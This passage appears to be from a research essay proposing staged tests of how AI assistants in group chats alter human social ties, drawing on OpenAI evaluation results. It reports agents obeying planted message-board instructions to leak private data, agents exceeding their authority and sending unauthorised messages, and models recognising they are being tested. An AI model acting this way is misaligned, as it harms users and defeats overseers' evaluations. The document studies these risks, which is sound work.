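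The tests with other agents also examine one agent at a time. In the message board test, an agent had a browsing task but no internet access, only a simulated board that already contained messages urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs and never followed the instructions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, engaged in 84% and followed them in 52%. This is good evidence that the newer model is harder to mislead in this way, but the test can't show how a group of agents would organise itself, because the messages were written in advance. OpenAI adds that in internal testing it had noticed agents working for the same user contacting each other, but that none of its measurements captured this.

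Even for a single agent, a longer test can reveal problems that a shorter one misses. OpenAI's "dots" are agents that run continuously and follow up on a user's work by text message, email and Slack. In one test, a dot was given a series of tasks and had to infer what it was authorised to do as it went. It exceeded its authority in 8.6% of series with seven tasks and 19.7% of series with twelve. If every task carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would be about 14%, so extrapolating from the shorter series would have underestimated the risk.

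### Why acceptable replies can still change a network

Suppose a company grades $N$ conversations separately and reports the average:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} s(c)$$

where $s(c)$ is the grade for conversation $c$. The average depends on which replies the assistant gave, but a network also depends on who received them.

In the office of eight, before the AI account arrived, suppose a private assistant tells Boris to ask Emil about a contract and tells Greta to ask Alice about a budget. If both follow the advice, the number of ties between the camps rises from two to four, and assortativity by opinion falls from 0.714 to 0.5. If Boris and Greta swap questions, the assistant sends Boris to Alice and Greta to Emil. They already talk to these colleagues, so the network doesn't change. A grader who checks whether each reply is correct would score both cases the same, because the assistant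 gives the same two replies in each.

Some problems are also visible only across many replies, so grading each reply separately would miss them. Suppose ten employees know equally well how to handle contracts, and 100 colleagues each ask the assistant whom to consult. If it always names Greta, each answer is correct, but she gets all 100 requests. The Gini coefficient of requests among the ten employees is then 0.9, whereas it would be 0 if the assistant spread its recommendations evenly.

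Even a test of a whole group conversation can mislead if people are free to leave. Huq and colleagues point out that a discussion may seem more positive because those who felt uncomfortable or unheard have left. For example, five members' messages might have tone scores of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.5, which average 0.1. If the last two members leave, the average rises to 0.4 although nobody has become friendlier. A company that measured only the tone of the remaining messages would count this as an improvement.

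Large datasets of conversations with AI usually include only one person per conversation. Migliarini and colleagues compare their Grok data with three earlier collections. The largest, WildChat, has about 2.6 million messages from 204,736 users, but every conversation is between one user and an assistant. A test built from such conversations can't show whether another person would have joined in, stayed silent or left.

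When agents write on people's behalf, counting unauthorised messages can miss changes in who talks to whom. In OpenAI's office tests, GPT-6 Astra sent unauthorised messages to outsiders less often than GPT-5.6 Sol (1.7% against 12.9%, without the usual instructions about asking for approval). But if Ines's agent and Greta's agent settle every contract question by email with their users' approval, Ines and Greta may stop talking. None of those messages would be errors, and the email record would still show a strong tie between the two women, perhaps stronger than before.

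Finally, an effect may be too small to find in a trial but large across a population. Suppose an assistant causes one user in a thousand to lose touch with a friend each month. A month-long trial with 1,000 users would contain about one such case, which would be hard to distinguish from friendships that lapse anyway. OpenAI reports that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. At that scale, the same effect would cause about a million people to lose touch with a friend every month.

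Single-conversation tests can still measure some of the behaviour that might lead to structural change. A company could count how often an assistant suggests asking a colleague, or how often it answers a question in a group chat before any member has had time to. These counts are easy to collect, and a sudden change after a model update would be a useful warning. But researchers would first have to study people to establish how the counts relate to the ties between them.

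### Frameworks that ask for more

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023) proposed evaluating AI at three layers: capability (what a system produces), human interaction (what happens when people use it), and systemic impact (effects on society, the economy and the environment). It found that most existing evaluations concentrated on capability.

For an assistant in a group chat, the first layer would include the quality of its replies, the second whether a member comes to rely on it, and the third how members' ties to each other change. OpenAI's simulated conversations fall between the first two layers, because they develop over time but involve no real user. A system can do well at one layer and badly at the next, as the assistant that always recommends Greta does.

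*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that groups of AI agents can fail: they may not coordinate when they should, they may come into conflict, or they may collude against people's interests. Network effects are among its seven risk factors, because a small change in how agents are connected can greatly change how the whole group behaves. The message board test addresses a small part of this agenda by testing whether an agent can resist bad instructions from others. The framework mostly concerns networks of AI agents, so anyone applying it to a community of people would have to add the human-only network.

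European law already requires some companies to assess more than single replies. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must assess systemic risks at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include negative effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public health and the protection of minors. The platform or regulator would have to connect a change in social ties to one of the listed risks. A chatbot that divided political communities could fall under civic discourse, but one that fragmented a gardening forum probably wouldn't qualify.

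The EU's AI Act applies to models rather than platforms. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include effects on society as a whole. The accompanying voluntary code of practice names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the most relevant to social networks, but an AI can change who talks to whom without manipulating anyone.

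Neither law's approach fits structural effects perfectly. The company that trains a model may not know where others will deploy it or what instructions they will give it, and the chat experiments showed that instructions can determine the effect. The platform knows both and holds the records of ties. It therefore seems better to require the platform to test for effects on the network, with the model's provider supplying information about how the model behaves and when it changes.

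### A test in stages

Suppose a messaging app wants to add an AI assistant to the group chats of 200 local associations, such as sports clubs and residents' groups. The assistant would answer questions in the chat and suggest replies. The following test is a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

| Stage | Precedent | Added in this proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Fix ties, measures and limits | Huq and colleagues preregistered their experiment | a limit on the acceptable loss of human ties |
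| Simulate | OpenAI replayed past tasks with its new model | a published forecast of changes in ties |
| Run small groups | Huq and colleagues ran 80 chat sessions | final rounds without the assistant |
| Release to random communities | trials of microfinance and health visits mapped people's ties | the same design for a chat assistant |
| Measure the human-only network | Li and colleagues tracked ties between humans after exposure to bots | random assignment and a count of messages written by agents |
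| Withdraw the assistant | a trial asked ChatGPT users to give up AI for two weeks | withdrawal from whole communities, with ties as the outcome |

### Fixing the measures before anyone sees the data

Counting shared membership in a group chat as a tie would miss most changes, because every member would be tied to every other. The app could instead record a tie if two people each replied to or mentioned the other at least once in four weeks. Many answers in a chat aren't marked as replies, so the researchers should check a sample of messages by hand. They should also repeat the analysis with a looser definition of a tie, because an assistant that encouraged people to use the reply button could seem to create ties that already existed.

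The main outcome could be the share of human ties from before the release that still exist three months later. Secondary outcomes could include the number of new human ties, how many of those connect different subgroups, and how many members receive no reply from another person. Naming one main outcome in advance matters because, with 20 independent measures and the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one would appear significant by luck is 64%.

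Evaluations should use measures that can detect damage before a network breaks apart. Li and colleagues note that a network can lose many ties while everyone can still reach everyone else, if only indirectly, until a few more losses split it. For example, in a camp of four people who all talk to each other, three of the six ties could disappear without splitting the group, but losing any of the remaining three would then split it. Until that point, the number of components would stay at one, although density would already have halved.

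Before seeing the results, the team also needs to set a limit that would stop the release. For example, it might decide that the assistant must not reduce the share of human ties that survive by more than five percentage points. The number is a judgement, and if the team chose it afterwards, it could easily excuse any result.

### Simulation and small groups

The simulation would be used to find obvious problems and help plan the later stages, since a realistic simulated network does not prove that its forecasts are accurate. OpenAI's replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks is a partial precedent. OpenAI kept each conversation up to its final turn, had GPT-6 Astra write a new ending, and simulated the results of any tools it used. When another model was asked to pick the real version from each pair, it chose the replayed one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were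 indistinguishable.

The app could replay old group chats in the same way, with the assistant adding a message. This would show when the assistant interrupts and whom it recommends, but not what the members would have written next, because they wrote the archived replies without seeing its message. To show that, the simulation would have to generate the members' behaviour too.

The assistant might also behave differently in a test. Signs that the model recognised an evaluation appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% of the original ones, which several models had produced. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more such signs than GPT-6 Astra. Later stages reduce this problem because the assistant works in real chats.

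The small-group stage would add human participants, following the design of the chat experiment by Huq and her coauthors. The sessions should use the exact instructions planned for release. Evaluators would remove the assistant for the last few rounds of some sessions, which would give an early indication of whether its effect continues without it.

These sessions are too short to show what happens to friendships, so a good result shouldn't be enough for a general release. But the company should stop the test if the result is bad, since it would have no good reason to try the same version on real communities.

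### Release to random communities

The app would then randomly choose 100 of the 200 associations to receive the assistant. Randomising whole associations limits interference, although someone who belongs to two could still carry an effect between them. The app should record shared memberships beforehand and assign associations that share many members to the same group.

Suppose the tie survival rate has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across associations. With 100 associations in each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 2.8. If survival is one point lower with the assistant, the plausible range runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.8. This rules out a loss of more than five points, so the assistant passes.

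With only 20 associations in each group, the same estimate would have a margin of error of 6.2 points. The result would again be "no significant effect", but a loss of seven points would remain plausible. The test should therefore require the company to rule out a loss larger than the limit. If the company only had to avoid finding a significant loss, it could pass by running a trial too small to detect one. OpenAI similarly warns that observing no failures in its own tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

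Researchers should measure the network both with and without the AI account. For the human-only network, they must also decide how to treat AI-written messages sent under a person's name. They could sensibly report two versions, one that includes all of these messages and one that leaves out those an agent sent without the person reading them. Messages based on suggestions should stay in both versions, because a person chose to send them, but the app should log how many there were.

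### Withdrawal

After three months, the app would remove the assistant from a random half of the associations that had it. It would then have three groups to compare: those that never had the assistant, those that kept it and those that lost it. The share of the effect that disappears is

$$R = \frac{Y_{\text{withdrawn}} - Y_{\text{kept}}}{Y_{\text{never}} - Y_{\text{kept}}}$$

where each $Y$ is a group's average on the same measure. If associations without the assistant average 80 ties between subgroups, those that kept it average 70 and those that lost it average 76, then $R$ is 0.6, so 60% of the loss has been recovered. The formula is useful only if the assistant had a clear effect, because dividing by a difference close to zero would produce meaningless values.

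The total number of ties could recover without the old ties returning. For example, Carla might start talking to Farid instead of resuming contact with Emil. The new tie may be just as good if the association mainly needs some connection between its subgroups, but not if Emil had relied on Carla for support. Researchers therefore need to track ties between specific pairs of people as well as the total number.

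Losing a familiar tool can itself disturb a group for a few weeks, so the follow-up should last about as long as the assistant was present. The app should also let people keep the assistant if they need it to take part at all, for example for translation, and should analyse their associations separately.

### Cost, privacy and control

A test like this takes months, which is longer than the time between model updates. The small-group stage needs fairly few participant hours. The chat experiment used roughly 356, with 711 participants spending about half an hour each. The larger burden for a company would be delaying a feature for half of its users, and perhaps falling behind a competitor that does no testing.

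Requiring the full sequence for every update would be unreasonable. A company could run all of it when it first places an assistant among people, then repeat only the small-group stage when it substantially changes the model or its instructions. It could also withhold the assistant from a random set of associations for longer, as a comparison for measuring slow effects and the effects of updates, though those associations would have to wait for a feature they might want.

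Privacy is a harder objection. To measure the human-only network, researchers need records about people who never used the assistant. Even without any text, a list of who replies to whom can reveal private information, such as membership of a support group for an illness. The app's operator could calculate the measures on its own systems and release only totals for each association, combining small associations so that outsiders can't identify anyone. Most of the proposed measures don't require researchers to read messages. The hand-checked sample does, but it could come from members who agree to share theirs.

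Measuring assortativity by opinion would be more intrusive because it requires knowing members' opinions. Guessing them from private messages would be hard to justify for a product test. A voluntary survey is better, but if people with unpopular opinions decline to answer, the network will look more uniform than it is. For some communities, it may be right to leave opinion out and accept a less complete test.

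The test also depends on the company whose product is being tested, which controls the random assignment, the records and the decision to publish. Selective reporting would be easier to spot if the company published a plan naming the main outcome before the test began, and an independent team could repeat the calculations inside the company.

OpenAI already lets outside organisations test its models before release, but a test of how a model changes social networks would need much more time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, which is too short to observe a friendship lapse. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the window was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested. Regulators could require a longer test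 for large platforms, building on the EU's duty to assess risky features in advance, but smaller apps would still have to volunteer.

### When is a structural change a harm?

A community has no correct density or assortativity. Suppose a false cure becomes popular on a patients' forum, and an assistant helps some members recognise that it doesn't work. They stop talking to the cure's supporters and start following a few doctors. The forum becomes more sorted by belief and attention more concentrated, but those members are better informed. Less sorting can also be harmful. Bereaved parents in a support group have ties mainly to other bereaved parents, and an assistant that steered their conversations towards outsiders might weaken the close relationships they joined for.

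One reasonable standard is whether the network still does what its members use it for. On the patients' forum, members might write 1,000 replies to each other in a normal month but only 600 after an assistant arrives, because the assistant answers questions about opening hours and forms. If 90% of posts from people in distress still get a reply from another member within a day, the forum may have lost little that mattered. If that share falls to 60%, members have lost something important, even if the AI account keeps everyone connected in the recorded network. A structural measure is therefore more informative when combined with a measure of what the ties provide.

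Averages can hide who bears the loss. In a community of 100 people, the average number of contacts might fall from ten to nine. This could mean that everyone lost one contact, or that five people lost all ten of theirs and fifty others lost one each. Most people would consider the second result much worse. Evaluations should therefore also count the members who receive no reply from another person.

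The members' own purposes aren't a sufficient standard, because a network also affects people outside it. If an assistant caused a group that organises harassment to break up, the group's members would lose something they valued, but their targets would benefit. A closed group can suit everyone in it while spreading rumours about its neighbours. The risks listed in the Digital Services Act include effects on rights, elections and public health, so they offer a rough way to take outsiders into account.

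People's free choices don't show that the resulting change is acceptable to them, because each person chooses only for herself. A member who asks the assistant instead of the forum saves ten minutes, but may still want a forum where people answer each other. If everyone makes the same choice, the forum could become too quiet to be useful, although nobody wanted that. After the withdrawal stage, when members have experienced the community with and without the assistant, researchers could ask which they would prefer for the group as a whole. Researchers should also ask people who left during the trial, since the remaining members are likely to be those whom the change suited.

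How much evidence is needed before a wide release also depends on whether the change can be reversed. If ties recover within weeks of withdrawing the assistant, a company can reasonably release it while some doubt remains, as long as it keeps measuring and is prepared to remove it. The evidence should be stronger if ties don't recover. In either case, representatives of the communities should help set the limit before the trial begins. Otherwise, the company could describe a loss of ties as less segregation and a rise in sorting as stronger communities, and those claims would be difficult to disprove.
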